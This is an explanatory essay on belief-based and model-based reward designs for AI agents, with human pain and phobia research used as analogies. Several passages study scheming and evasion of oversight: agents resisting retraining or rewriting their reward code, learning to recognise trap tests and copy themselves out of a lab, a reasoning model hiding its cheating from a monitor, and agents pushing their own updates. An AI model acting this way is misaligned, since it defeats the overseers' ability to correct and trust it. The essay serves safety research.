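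The designer has to write the scoring rule before the agent has learned its model, so she can't name a variable inside the model. Instead, she writes a description, perhaps a person's name, address and photograph, and a matching program looks for the part of the model that fits. If nothing fits, the agent fails or keeps exploring. The designer therefore has to know something about the agent's environment in advance.

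In Hibbard's main example, the environment has three hidden bits that run through a repeating cycle, except that one of them flips at random 1% of the time. The agent sees two of the bits and scores 1 whenever its guess matches the third. It can also overwrite what it sees, which gives it a simple delusion box.

The agent leaves the box alone because faking the view doesn't make its guesses more likely to be right. With a clear view, it can always guess correctly, because the third bit copies one it saw a step earlier. If it blinded itself, the random flips would accumulate, and after about 70 steps its guesses would be right only about 72% of the time.

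Hibbard acknowledges that he shows this by example and doesn't prove it for a broad class of agents. In a world without randomness, an agent that had learned the model would lose nothing by blinding itself. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) directly challenges *Model-based Utility Functions*, arguing that some scores based on the model's state reward self-delusion. It also reports Hibbard's reply that his functions are different in spirit. The choice of what to score clearly matters, because if the scored state includes the agent's own sensor readings, the agent can raise its score by faking them.

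The agent also needs an accurate model. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2013) replies that an agent with a bad model has simpler problems than self-delusion; for example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself while trying to dry his hair.

### Beliefs as the input

Everitt and colleagues generalize Hibbard's idea to R_t = R(B_t), where B_t is the agent's belief state, such as a list of probabilities or the internal state of a neural network. Observations no longer enter the reward directly and are used only to keep the beliefs accurate.

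If the belief state is a list of probabilities, the rule for updating it is standard. Let b(s) be the probability that the world is in state s. After action a and observation o′, the new belief is

b′(s′) ∝ P(o′ | s′) Σ P(s′ | s, a) b(s),

where the sum runs over all s. As *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs* (2024) points out, chance enters only through the next observation, and the updating itself is deterministic. An agent that follows the formula can't think its way to a more pleasant belief.

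Whether the dinner-table robot can gain by choosing what to look at depends on the reward rule. Suppose it is 60% sure that the table is clear, and looking would tell it for certain. If the reward equals its confidence that the table is clear, it earns 0.6 without looking. If it looks, it has a 60% chance of earning 1 and a 40% chance of earning 0, which also averages 0.6, so it can raise its average reward only by clearing plates.

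Other rules upset this balance. If the reward is 1 only when confidence is above 90%, the robot has a reason to look, because it gets no reward without looking. Everitt and colleagues favor this kind of rule because it encourages an agent to make its success visible. If the reward is 1 whenever confidence is above 50%, the robot has a reason not to look, because it gets 1 by not looking and 0.6 on average by looking.

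The predictive model that produces the beliefs may also change. One version might record 90% confidence that the table is clear as (0.9, 0.1), and a later version might record the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). Unchanged reward code would then reward the opposite behavior.

Everitt and colleagues make two claims about whether such an agent has a reason to interfere with its own predictive model. For both, they assume that the reward function is fixed and that the model affects the world only through the agent's actions.

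An agent that foresees how a different world model would change its later choices may have a reason to keep its current one. It could therefore resist further training, even if that training would make the model more accurate. Or it could accept the new model and rewrite its reward code to match.

An agent that plans as if its present model will guide all its later actions has no reason to influence the model, as long as it also doesn't treat future models as evidence about the world. This is the same deliberately false assumption that made the grid agent accept a correction to its reward function.

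The grid with fake diamonds shows how an agent's beliefs can stay accurate when its observations don't. The fakes disappear if the agent adds a fifth, so its view may become clear again. A model trained to predict future views will therefore do better if it tracks where the real diamond is. If the fakes could never disappear, training would do less to make the model track the diamond. Even with accurate beliefs, the design prevents input tampering only if the reward code interprets them correctly. Everitt and colleagues give pseudo-code for their agents and leave experiments to later work.

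### Mixing forecasts with bodily signals

In Byrnes's model of the brain, reward depends partly on what the animal is thinking. *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* calls this a partially grounded reward, because it mixes learned forecasts with signals from outside the world model, and uses a salty cracker as an example.

Someone thinks of eating a cracker, and a learned predictor forecasts that the plan will bring salt. The brainstem and hypothalamus receive information about the body's salt level from the body itself, not through the world model. If salt is low, they reward the thought immediately, before the person tastes the cracker.

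A simple version of the rule is r = Σ w_i(body) × P_i(thought). Each P_i is a learned forecast, such as how much salt the plan will bring. Each weight w_i is hard-wired and depends on the state of the body. If the salt forecast is 0.8, the weight might be +5 in a person who lacks salt and −1 in one who has plenty, so the same thought gets a reward of 4 or −0.8, respectively.

Thoughts can therefore change this reward immediately, unlike Hibbard's score. The effect is limited because the thought doesn't change the weights, and the innate circuit corrects the forecast once salt arrives or fails to arrive. Hunger neurons seem to follow a similar pattern, going quiet at the sight of food but staying quiet only if calories reach the gut.

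Byrnes suggests the design for machines because an advanced agent will probably need many reward signals per second. Reliable signals, such as a person's considered judgment, are rare and hard to obtain. Purely learned signals are plentiful but only as good as the model that produces them. Mixing the two is a compromise between reliability and quantity.

He sees two other advantages. Engineers could inspect a few dozen separate forecasts more easily than one complicated value function, and they could change an agent's motivation immediately by changing the weights. He admits that he has no specific plan for choosing or training the forecasts, and nobody appears to have built a complete system of this kind.

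### A fixed cost on predicted states

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, proposed a related architecture in his 2022 paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. His agent minimizes a cost instead of maximizing a reward. One module encodes the current scene as a state. Another proposes a series of actions, and the world model predicts the states that would follow. A cost module scores each predicted state, and the agent adjusts the actions to make the total cost as low as it can. It then carries out the first action or two and plans again.

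The cost has two parts, a fixed intrinsic cost and a trainable critic. The intrinsic cost covers damage, low energy and other basic drives. The critic estimates the intrinsic cost that will arise after the steps the agent simulates. LeCun wants the intrinsic cost not to change through learning, so that the agent can't drift toward bad behavior, but a separate module can change how much each drive counts during a given task.

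LeCun's planning agent applies its hard-wired cost directly to the states that its learned world model imagines, whereas Byrnes's has to score imagined situations with learned estimates. LeCun's world model learns by predicting what comes next, so a high cost doesn't directly train it to make a danger look harmless. But the agent searches for plans with a low predicted cost, and may find ones that the model is wrong about.

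In *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, Byrnes calls LeCun's analysis of intrinsic cost "cursory and flawed", though he credits LeCun with having a proposal at all. Byrnes wrote a separate critique in 2023, and two of his general objections to reward proposals apply here.

One problem with these designs is that nobody knows what to write in the hand-coded part of the reward. A penalty for damage is easy to imagine, but no one has a rule that reliably produces concern for people.

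The other concerns the critic. The fixed cost covers only the steps that the agent simulates, so its long-term plans depend on the critic's learned estimate of later costs, which may not match the fixed cost. People who refuse an addictive drug show such a mismatch. They may welcome it, but an engineer whose agent had one would find that the agent wasn't following the cost she had written.

The closest working system may be Meta's V-JEPA 2, released in 2025. It plans a robot arm's movements by predicting how actions would change its learned representation of the scene, then choosing those that bring the representation closer to that of a goal image. The distance between the two representations is a fixed cost function, but the system has no drives and no critic. It would probably still treat the photograph of the cleared table as the goal, because the two would have similar representations.

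### Rules that depend on a learned detector

A reward machine is a hand-written rule for tasks with several stages. Rodrigo Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced it in 2018. *Adversarial Attacks to Reward Machine-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) says the approach has stood out in research combining neural networks with symbolic rules.

The machine is a small diagram of numbered states. It moves from one state to another when certain labels become true, and each move can give a reward. For the dinner table, it might start in state 0, move to state 1 when "plates in hand" becomes true, and move to state 2 when "plates in sink" becomes true, with a reward of 1 for the second move. If "plate broken" becomes true, the task might end with no reward.

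In early experiments the simulator supplied correct labels. A robot in a real dining room would need a detector, trained on labelled examples, to supply them from camera images. The machine's memory gives some protection, because a photograph of a clean table would earn the robot nothing if it had skipped "plates in hand". But the robot could still earn reward by finding views that fooled the detector at each stage.

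Ordinary detection errors cause trouble even without tampering. Andrew Li and colleagues studied this problem in 2022 and 2024, in one case with an agent that must dig up gold but can't easily tell it from a worthless lookalike. Suppose the detector gives a rock a 30% chance of being gold. Rounding that to yes or no discards the uncertainty. Treating every reading as fresh evidence is worse, because after five digs at the same rock the machine would assign a probability of 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%, to the agent having found gold. An agent rewarded according to that probability could get more reward by digging repeatedly in one place.

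Li's team got better results by training a network to estimate the machine's state from the whole history. Such a network can learn that a second look at the same rock gives no new information. The hand-written rule then takes a belief about the task as its input, so it is a belief-based reward for tasks that engineers can write down as a sequence of steps.

### Features inside a language model

Researchers have also computed rewards from a language model's internal activations. A probe is a small network that takes these activations as input and estimates whether some concept applies, such as whether a statement is false. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used probes to train the language model Gemma-3-12B-IT to make up fewer facts.

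The model first wrote long answers to questions about biology, law, history and other subjects. A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, picked out the factual claims and checked them with web searches. The probes learned to predict these verdicts from the activations of a frozen copy of Gemma.

During training, when a probe rated a claim as likely to be false, the model had to maintain, retract or correct it. Two other probes estimated the probability that a retraction or correction had fixed the problem. The reward was this probability multiplied by the original Gemma's scores for legibility and staying on topic.

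The complete system made up 58% fewer facts than the original model. That system included the probes that monitored the model's answers and a step that chose the best of 32 attempted corrections. The model's improvement during training accounted for only 10 of the 58 percentage points. Another 35 came from inserting corrections while the model was still writing, which made the rest of the answer more accurate, and 13 came from the corrections themselves. With the same monitoring and inserted corrections, the original model made up roughly 31% fewer facts, so much of the benefit didn't require the new reward. The probes were about 90 times cheaper to run per rewarded correction than Gemini with web search.

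The method computes the reward from the activations of a frozen copy of the model, which processes only the text that the trained model has written. The trained model therefore can't change its score by changing how it represents things internally. It can still learn to write text that misleads the frozen copy, as it could with any learned grader. Prasad and colleagues expect simple probes to leave less room for this than a large reward model, because a simple probe can represent fewer wrong rules that fit the same data.

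Applying probes to the model being trained is more controversial. *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* quotes the AI safety writers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Zvi Mowshowitz, who warn that training against a detector of bad thoughts also favors bad thoughts that the detector misses. Byrnes agrees that this is a problem for today's language models.

He thinks brains partly avoid the problem because they store beliefs and desires separately. Reward trains the desires and prediction trains the beliefs, so reward doesn't directly push a belief into a form the innate circuits can't recognize. He later conceded that this could happen indirectly, when a plan that happens to evade the detector earns reward and becomes more common.

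*It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* defends this research, though its author says he doesn't yet trust any lie detector for language models. A commenter on the post is less worried about using a probe's output only as a reward, where training doesn't send gradients back through the probe to the activations. Training could still make the probe unreliable.

### Agents that learn the reward itself

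All these designs learn facts and keep the rule for valuing them mostly fixed, but another family of designs learns the rule. In Everitt and colleagues' version, called direct learning, the agent treats the user's intended reward function as an unknown fact and what the user says and does as evidence about it.

Such an agent can't tamper with the function it pursues, because that function is a fact about the user. Under assumptions like those in the earlier proofs, its only reason to influence the user's feedback is to make that feedback more informative. This is mostly desirable, although an agent could also get information by forcefully interrogating someone.

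The weak point is the rule that connects evidence to preferences. The agent never observes the intended reward, so it can't learn this rule from experience and the designer must supply it. She might assume that people act roughly rationally to get what they want. That assumption would fail for feedback the agent had corrupted. An agent with the wrong rule might also treat a genuine correction as uninformative.

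A robot with a belief-based reward for a clear dinner table can learn exactly where the plates are, but, unlike a direct learner, it can't learn that the guests want them left for a second course. On the other hand, an engineer can examine a fixed reward rule line by line, and the agent's experience won't change it.

Some methods fall between hand-coded and learned rewards. *RLAF* (2025) uses a hand-written automaton, similar to a reward machine, to decide which of two attempts at a task was better. A network then learns a reward function from these comparisons. The network's inputs include the agent's beliefs about what it can't see and its confidence about which stage of the task it has reached. Because the network, not the automaton, computes the reward, the agent can exploit the network's errors.

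### Dangers and needs that a sensor can't show

In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes uses a spider to explain why evolution might have let learned beliefs affect reward. The genome can build a circuit that detects a large spider in view, but once the spider crawls behind the sofa, nothing in the visual signal shows it, and only a learned model can represent it.

If reward depended on sight alone, someone who saw a spider and then closed her eyes would get immediate relief. She might still fear hidden spiders at first because they resemble visible ones, but the fear would weaken each time no negative reward followed. If a learned predictor feeds into the innate circuit, the hidden spider can keep producing a real negative reward. In defer mode, the forecast isn't corrected toward zero just because the spider is out of sight.

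The example isn't decisive, because an agent that plans ahead could fear a hidden spider without any such mechanism, by predicting that it might come out and bite. A friend suffering far away is a stronger example. The friend's suffering may never affect the agent, so a reward based on the agent's own senses would give it no reason to care. Byrnes thinks human compassion depends on rewards triggered by the belief that someone is suffering.

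The Dead Sea salt experiment, which Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge published in 2013, supports a similar arrangement for bodily needs. Rats learned to avoid a lever whose appearance signalled a squirt of intensely salty water. The researchers then used drugs to make the rats short of salt for the first time in their lives. When the lever next appeared, the rats ran to it and sniffed and nibbled it, even though they had not yet tasted salt while deprived of it.

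A rat that had stored only one learned value for the lever, say −1, should have kept avoiding it until it tasted the salt and found it good. The immediate change fits Byrnes's account, in which the forecast and the need are separate. The experiment doesn't show which parts of the brain do this, and the result would also fit an agent like LeCun's that applied a fixed cost to an imagined taste.

### Does a reward that is blind to thought teach an agent not to get caught?

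Byrnes makes his most ambitious argument for these designs in *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming*. A reward function that does not depend on the agent's thoughts, which he calls behaviorist, can punish a lie only when something reveals it. Training therefore sometimes rewards lying and sometimes punishes it, but it consistently rewards not getting caught. He argues that a powerful agent would come to want to avoid getting caught. It might cooperate while it was watched, while looking for a chance to copy itself out of the laboratory and gain power.

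Engineers could set traps, offering the agent fake chances to misbehave and punishing it when it takes them. Byrnes expects the agent to learn to recognize the traps. A prisoner punished for several failed escapes still wants to leave, and will if a riot leaves the front gate open.

The strongest objection, made by one commenter on the post, is that overseers don't need to be perfect, only good enough that the agent can't systematically exploit them. Suppose the reward for a lie is 2 when the overseer misses it and −10 when the overseer catches it. If the overseer catches 90% of lies and misses the rest at random, the average reward for lying is −8.8, and the agent does better by being honest. But if all the misses occur in tasks too long for the overseer to check, and the agent can identify those tasks, the reward for lying in them is 2 every time.

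So the argument depends on whether the agent can predict the misses. Byrnes assumes that a sufficiently capable agent will, and his reply about traps makes the same assumption. The commenter accuses him of treating the dangerous AI as perfectly capable and its AI monitors as flawed. This criticism is reasonable, since the monitors could improve as the agent does. Byrnes revised part of his post in response, but still thinks that even a few rewarded violations would teach the agent the wrong lesson.

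Another objection is that training rewards cover a limited period. If a reward arrives at most an hour after the action, training favors secret power-seeking only if it brings reward within that hour. Byrnes replies that people plan much further ahead than they have ever waited for a reward. His ten-year-old son, for example, has a thirty-year career plan. This reply applies better to the brain-like agents he has in mind than to today's language models, and he grants that short reward periods are probably limiting the harm from current training. Another commenter expects the periods to lengthen as companies train models on longer tasks.

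The most awkward objection to Byrnes's preferred designs is that an agent with an imperfect reward for its thoughts could learn to produce the internal signs of sincerity without being sincere, just as it could learn to hide a lie. Byrnes partly agrees. He notes that curiosity is already a reward that depends on an agent's internal state, and he thinks it makes the problem harder. He also says he has not yet explained exactly why the argument should fail for rewards like human compassion.

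The main reason to read an agent's thoughts is therefore that the agent may find it harder to fake a thought than to hide an action. This is plausible if reward can't directly change the agent's beliefs, but nobody has tested it in a capable agent.

### The designs side by side

| Design | What the reward code takes as input | Who trains that input | How the agent can move it | What exists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
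| Model-based utility | Hidden variables in the learned world model | The agent, by fitting its own history | By changing the world; faking its view doesn't help in the examples | Mathematics and two toy examples |
| Belief-based reward | The belief state | The agent, by learning to predict observations | By changing the world, or by choosing what to observe under some rules | Mathematics, pseudo-code and a worked grid example |
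| Partially grounded reward | Learned forecasts and direct bodily or sensor signals | The innate circuit, through later corrections | By thinking, until a correction arrives | A theory of the brain |
| Intrinsic cost | Current and predicted states of the world model | The agent, by learning to predict | By choosing plans, including ones the model is wrong about | Robot planners with a single goal |
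| Reward machine | Labels from a detector | Engineers, using labelled examples | By completing the steps or misleading the detector | Simulated agents, some with noisy labels |
| Feature-based reward | Probe readings from a frozen model | Engineers, using a stronger model's verdicts | By changing the text it writes | A trained 12-billion-parameter language model |

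## How do belief-based rewards go wrong, and what limits the damage?

When a reward depends on an agent's beliefs, errors in those beliefs cause errors in the reward. An expectation can distort the evidence that should correct it, and an agent can get more reward from a comforting belief than from fixing the problem. Reward code can also compute the wrong reward from an accurate belief.

The damage stays small when a signal that the belief can't change keeps reaching the learning process. Engineers have tested several ways to preserve such a signal, including frozen encodings, separate networks for checking estimates, and approval given separately from the action being judged. Nobody appears to have tested a limit on how much a belief can count toward a reward, or combined all these safeguards in one agent.

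### Expectation in its own teaching signal

Placebo relief can be modeled as a weighted average, F = kE + (1 − k)N, where F is the pain a patient feels, E is the pain she expects and N is the nerve signal. Her expectation changes the pain she feels, and that pain shapes what she expects next time, so her expectation changes the evidence that should correct it.

Suppose the signal is 6 out of 10, she expects 3, and the weight k on her expectation is 0.4. She feels 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 6 = 4.8, so her error is 1.8, even though the signal was 3 higher than she expected. If her learning rate α is 0.5, her expectation rises by half the error, to 3.9. If she could learn from the signal itself, her expectation would rise to 4.5.

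Each repetition multiplies the gap between signal and expectation by 1 − α(1 − k), which is 0.7 here and 0.5 with a clean signal. After five repetitions the gap shrinks from 3 to about 0.5, or to 0.09 with a clean signal. The expectation still converges on the signal eventually. Correction stops completely only if k is 1, when she feels exactly what she expects.

The gap closes much more slowly if she also gives little weight to evidence against her expectation. If she learns from such evidence at a rate of 0.05, each repetition multiplies the gap by 0.97, and halving it takes about 23 repetitions instead of two.

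Byrnes's model of the brain has the same weakness. His innate circuit outputs S = wG + (1 − w)P, so the predictor P learns from an error of w(G − P), and k corresponds to 1 − w. Pure defer mode, where k is 1, keeps a hidden spider frightening but also preserves a groundless fear.

### Pain that confirms the forecast

Marieke Jepma and colleagues studied this loop in 2018. They taught 34 people to associate one symbol with low heat and another with painful heat, according to *The More Pain You Expect, The More You Feel, New Study Shows*, a university news release on the Association of American Universities website. For the next hour, each person lay in a brain scanner, saw one of the symbols, rated the pain they expected, received heat on a forearm or leg, and rated the pain they felt. The heat no longer depended on the symbol.

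People still reported more pain after the high-pain cue, whatever heat they received. Many also learned selectively. If they expected strong pain and got it, they might expect even more next time, but mild pain hardly changed their expectation. In *Expectations influence both pain perception and learning about pain* (University of Amsterdam, 2018), Jepma gives the example of a surgical patient who expects walking to hurt. When it doesn't, she may treat the painless walk as a coincidence and fail to notice that she is recovering.

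Besides pain ratings, the cues changed the body's automatic responses to pain and the Neurologic Pain Signature, the brain pattern that fake creams barely altered in much larger samples. Learned cues may influence pain processing more deeply than fake creams do, but the study was small and may have overstated the effect.

In *Social information creates self-fulfilling prophecies in judgments of pain*, Yazdanpanah, Jung and colleagues (2026) tested whether suggestion alone could start the same loop. Before each stimulus, they showed 111 people ten dots and said these were earlier participants' ratings of it, but the dots were random. One task used heat of 48, 49 or 50 °C, another used videos of people in pain, and a third had participants rotate objects mentally and rate the effort.

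In all three tasks, ratings moved toward the dots. The effect shrank only a little over three days and up to 72 trials per task. People also changed their expectations more after an error that agreed with the cue than after one that contradicted it.

The average weight on expectation was only 0.21 for pain. With a learning rate of 0.5, that would raise the factor from 0.5 to about 0.6, so contaminated pain alone can't explain why the expectations lasted. An invented example shows that selective learning can explain it, at least when the stimulus varies.

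Suppose the heat is 4 or 8 with equal probability after either cue. After the low-pain cue, a person learns at a rate of 0.5 when the heat is milder than expected and 0.05 when it is stronger. The two pulls balance at an expectation E where

0.5(E − 4) = 0.05(8 − E),

which gives E = 4.36. After the high-pain cue the rates are the other way round, and E settles at 7.64. With equal learning rates, both expectations would settle at 6.

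The weight k does not appear in this equation, so it affects how fast the expectations settle but not the values they settle at. It also determines how much the expectations change the pain. With k at 0.4, identical heat feels about 1.3 points worse after the high-pain cue, however long the experiment runs. This agrees with Jepma's modelling, in which the pain ratings kept reinforcing the cues only when expectation changed both the felt pain and the learning rate.

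The evidence for selective learning has a weakness. Yazdanpanah and colleagues first estimated the learning rate by comparing each change in expected pain with the preceding gap between expected and felt pain. After a low cue, people usually feel more pain than they expected, so when they feel less, their expectation was often unusually high. An unusually high rating tends to fall on the next trial even without learning, and this would look like fast learning from lower-than-expected pain.

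The team also fitted complete models to the ratings, which gives some protection. Models with two learning rates did best overall, although some participants in the video and rotation tasks seemed to just follow the dots. People can also revise what they first take a cue to mean. In *Dynamic learning of the meaning of information changes pain perception*, Hird, Charalambous and colleagues (2025) found that people did this according to the stimuli they received.

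### Can a fear become impossible to correct?

Phobias seem to be the extreme case. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, uses the term "trapped prior" for an expectation so strong that no evidence seems able to change it. He describes a patient with a dog phobia who spends a day locked in a room with a calm Rottweiler. She interprets a friendly jump as an attack, panics for hours, and leaves more afraid.

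Alexander developed the idea from *Better safe than sorry* (Van den Bergh, Brosschot and colleagues, 2020), which traces several kinds of mental disorder to one way of processing information that is helpful in the short term but harmful in the long term. In Alexander's account of their theory, the brain turns down the raw experience when it is too distressing, and so gives more weight to expectation exactly when the patient most needs to learn.

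The weighted average can't produce all of this. Suppose the patient expects a fear of 9, the calm dog by itself would cause 1, and k is 0.9. She feels 8.2, slightly less than she expected. With a learning rate of 0.5, her expectation falls to 8.6. An average always lies between the expectation and the signal, so it can slow the loss of fear but can't increase it.

Her fear grows only if her panic counts as a new harm. If panic adds 1.5 to the experience, she feels 9.7 and her expectation rises to 9.35. She correctly learns that being near dogs makes her miserable, but her own belief caused the misery. When reward depends on beliefs, a belief can produce the bad outcome it predicts.

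*Computation in Psychotherapy, or How Computational Psychiatry Can Aid Learning-Based Psychological Therapies* explains why avoidance, the more familiar account, is not enough to make fear grow. A patient who stays away from dogs never learns that they are safe, but no one avoids a feared thing every time, and each harmless encounter should reduce the fear slightly. Successful avoidance teaches the patient nothing, so it neither raises nor lowers the fear. The fear should therefore slowly decline unless the patient gives no weight to the possibility that the situation is safe.

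Alexander doubts that there is a point of no return. He suspects that correcting trapped expectations just takes more evidence than ordinary life supplies. The success of exposure therapy supports this milder view, but it casts doubt on his claim that sudden, intense exposure (flooding) doesn't work. The 2014 *Canadian clinical practice guidelines for the management of anxiety* found no evidence that either flooding or gradual exposure was more effective, though patients generally tolerate gradual exposure better.

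Treatment can also be quick. The review *Single-Session Therapy by Appointment for the Treatment of Anxiety Disorders* covers six studies, each with 28 to 55 participants, that compared one three-hour session with four or five sessions for adults with phobias. Patients improved with both. *One session treatment (OST) is equivalent to multi‐session cognitive behavioral therapy (CBT)* (Wright, Tindall and colleagues, 2022), a randomized trial with children, reached a similar conclusion. These results show that a fear can change within hours, but they aren't good evidence about flooding, because one-session treatment usually moves step by step toward the feared object.

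People with phobias don't seem to be slow learners in general. In *Individual threat-relevance accelerates belief-updating in conditioned hallucinations* (2026), people with a fear of spiders changed their beliefs faster when the cues were pictures of spiders. These beliefs were about whether they had heard a faint tone, so the result doesn't show that they would change their beliefs about spiders as quickly.

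### A check that belief can't alter

The remedy for a contaminated teaching signal is an occasional clean one. The slow learner's gap shrinks by 3% with each repetition, so 74% of it remains after ten. If one of the ten is a clean reading, from which she learns at the full rate of 0.5, only 38% remains.

The clean reading helps only if the patient's bias doesn't also affect how she learns from it. If she learns from it at a rate of 0.05, as she does from other unwelcome evidence, 72% of the gap remains and the check achieves almost nothing. In Byrnes's model, an override avoids this problem by replacing the forecast outright. Signals from the gut do something similar for hunger neurons, whose activity recovers within minutes if calories don't follow the sight of food. Jepma's surgical patient has no such circuit for her recovery, but a phone that records how far she walks each day could give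 her evidence that her expectations don't distort.

Engineers already know that value functions can contaminate teaching signals. An agent that learns from r + γV(b′) learns partly from its own estimate of the future. In Q-learning, a common method, the agent estimates the value of each possible action and uses the highest estimate in its teaching signal. If two actions are both worth 0 but each estimate is wrong by +1 or −1 at random, the highest estimate averages 0.5, and the agent learns from that inflated number.

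In 2015, Hado van Hasselt, Arthur Guez and David Silver tested a remedy for overestimation on Atari games. One network chose the action, and an older copy of it estimated the action's value. In the small example, an independent second estimate would average 0 because its errors are unrelated to the choice. The older copy was not fully independent, but the change reduced overestimation and improved scores in several games. Both networks still depended on the real game score, which their estimates could not change.

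### When believing is cheaper than acting

Selective learning distorts beliefs without anyone choosing the distortion. A more capable agent might prefer a false belief because it pays.

Suppose the pain signal is again 6, and the patient can remove its cause by doing something as unpleasant as a pain of 2, such as walking to the pharmacy. Or she can believe that she has no pain, which sets E to 0, so that she feels (1 − k) × 6. If k is 0.4, she feels 3.6, which is more than 2, so acting is better. If k is 0.8, she feels 1.2, so believing is better. Believing is better whenever k is above two thirds.

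The threshold rises if the problem lasts. If the untreated pain would continue for ten hours, walking to the pharmacy still reduces total reward by 2, but believing reduces it by 6(1 − k) every hour, so believing is better only if k is above about 0.97. Cohen's proposal to have agents maximize only the next few rewards reduces the incentive to tamper, but here it would give an agent more reason to comfort itself now, because the agent would ignore the later hours of pain.

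Capping k protects the patient only partly. With a cap of 0.5, the most comforting belief reduces a pain of 6 to 3, so she will still accept any remedy less unpleasant than a pain of 3. She will refuse a remedy as unpleasant as a pain of 4 or 5, although she would have accepted it without the comforting belief.

A cap also wastes good information. Suppose an expectation has a standard deviation of 5 and the signal has one of 10. The best weight on the expectation is 0.8, which gives an estimate with a standard deviation of about 4.5. A cap of 0.5 raises this to about 5.6, so limiting the error from biased expectations makes estimates less accurate when the expectation is unbiased. The weight of 0.21 that Yazdanpanah and colleagues measured is well below two thirds, but it is an average from a laboratory task and doesn't show that the brain enforces a limit.

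Trials of openly inert pills suggest that people can't simply choose to expect no pain, but people can influence their beliefs gradually. *Optimal Expectations* (2005), by the economists Markus Brunnermeier and Jonathan Parker, explains why some optimism would be beneficial. In their model, people enjoy looking forward to good things, but false hopes lead them to worse decisions. For example, if a bias of size d adds 0.4d through enjoyment and subtracts 2d² through worse decisions, the best bias is 0.1. It is above zero because a small error in belief usually changes decisions very little. An agent whose reward includes the enjoyment of anticipation would therefore gain from at least a slight bias.

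In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes proposes that people get a reward when they believe that someone they admire approves of them. Someone who realizes that a confusing remark an hour ago was a compliment gets the reward at that moment, from the thought alone. Imagining the approval also works, though more weakly, and Byrnes suspects that many people do this thousands of times a day. He equates the resulting feeling with pride. If he is right, brains tolerate a fair amount of reward from imagination, perhaps because imagining approval usually guides people toward behavior that would earn it.

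### When reward trains the world model

An engineer can try to prevent comforting beliefs by training the world model only to predict, and never to raise the reward. A simple calculation shows what happens otherwise. Let b be the agent's belief about a signal that is really 6. Prediction training tries to reduce ½(b − 6)², and reward training tries to reduce the felt pain, kb + (1 − k) × 6. If λ is the strength of the reward training compared with the prediction training, the belief settles at

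b = 6 − λk.

With k at 0.4 and λ at 1, the agent believes the signal is 5.6. With λ at 5, it believes the signal is 4. The belief is accurate only if reward doesn't train it (λ = 0) or doesn't depend on it (k = 0).

Africa and Ting rewarded language models with the grades the models gave themselves, an extreme case in which nothing rewards accuracy. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found a subtler effect in 2025. They trained a reasoning model on coding tasks while a second model read its written reasoning and penalized plans to cheat. The trained model kept cheating but stopped writing down its intentions. Written reasoning is not a belief state, but the result shows how training against evidence of an agent's thinking can make that evidence less informative.

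In *Mismatched No More* (2022), Benjamin Eysenbach and colleagues trained a world model and the agent that used it on the same objective. The model became optimistic, overstating the chance of moving toward rewarding situations. A second network, trained to tell imagined events from real ones, limited this optimism. The agents performed well, so some optimism can help an agent learn. It would be more worrying if a hand-coded reward took its inputs from the model, because the optimism would then raise the reward itself.

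MuZero, DeepMind's program for board games and Atari, trains its world model to forecast rewards, the value of positions and its own choice of moves. The model is trained to predict reward rather than seek it, so a forecast that is too high counts as an error. But the model doesn't need to represent facts that don't affect those forecasts, and Jinke He and colleagues found that it was poor at evaluating plans unlike those the program already followed. Such a model might never learn to represent where the plates are, even if the reward code needs that information.

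The Dreamer agents of Danijar Hafner and colleagues separate the two kinds of training more strictly. The world model learns from observations and rewards, and stays fixed while the agent practices in imagined situations. Dreamer agents have learned many games and control tasks this way, including collecting diamonds in Minecraft, so the separation is practical. Hafner's team tested the agents' performance, but not whether the separation prevents self-deception.

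Even with this separation, an agent can exploit errors in a model that it can't retrain. In *World Models* (2018), David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained an agent to dodge fireballs inside a learned model of a video game. The agent found ways of moving that stopped the model's monsters from firing. It survived for about 2,100 time steps in the model but only about 190 in the real game, where an agent moving at random survived for about 210. When Ha and Schmidhuber made the model more random, the agent survived for only about 920 steps there but about 1,090 in the real game.

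The extra randomness worked because the agent could no longer rely on any single error in the model. It limits exploitation but doesn't make the model more accurate, and too much of it lowered the real score again. Real experience is a better check, because a plan that depends on imaginary monsters fails the first time the agent tries it. But this check comes too late if the plan has irreversible consequences.

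### When the reward code misreads an accurate belief

A world model can be right about every plate on the table and still produce the wrong reward if training changes how it records its beliefs. For example, it might record 90% confidence in a clear table as two numbers, 0.9 and 0.1. Further training could swap these numbers, or gradually mix them the way rotating a graph's axes mixes a point's coordinates. If the layers that use them adjust to match, every prediction stays the same, so the change doesn't affect the prediction error. But the reward code is outside the network and doesn't adjust, so it still takes the first number as the confidence. That number is 0.73 after a rotation of 30 degrees and −0.1 after 90 degrees.

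Brains show the same drift. For *Representational drift in primary olfactory cortex* (2021), Carl Schoonover, Andrew Fink and colleagues recorded from single neurons in the smell cortex of mice over several weeks. On any given day, the neurons' activity was enough to tell smells apart. But a simple classifier trained only on the first day's recordings was barely more accurate than chance 32 days later.

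An innate circuit connected directly to those neurons would have the same problem as the classifier. Byrnes's learned predictors could avoid it because the innate circuit keeps sending them a teaching signal, so they can keep relearning what the cortex's activity means. They would still need overrides often enough to keep up with the drift, and a fear or desire that goes years without one might fade or attach to something else.

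Engineers can stop drift by freezing the encoding, as Prasad and colleagues did with the copy of the language model that supplied their rewards. Meta's V-JEPA 2 also plans with a frozen encoder, so the engineers' distance measure keeps its meaning while another part of the system learns how actions change the scene. But a frozen encoder can't learn about anything new. If the household buys glass plates that the encoder never learned to recognize, the encoder may represent a table full of them as empty.

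The engineer could instead let the world model keep learning and test the reward code after every update. She could keep 200 correctly labeled photographs of tables, stop issuing rewards whenever the code's readings of them change, and then refit the code to the new encoding. This catches misreadings only in situations like those in the photographs, and refitting gives the agent a new opportunity to tamper. Everitt and colleagues imagine an agent that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer and learns to write its own, replacing its reward function with one that always gives the maximum. The labels and updates therefore have to come through a channel that the agent can't write to.

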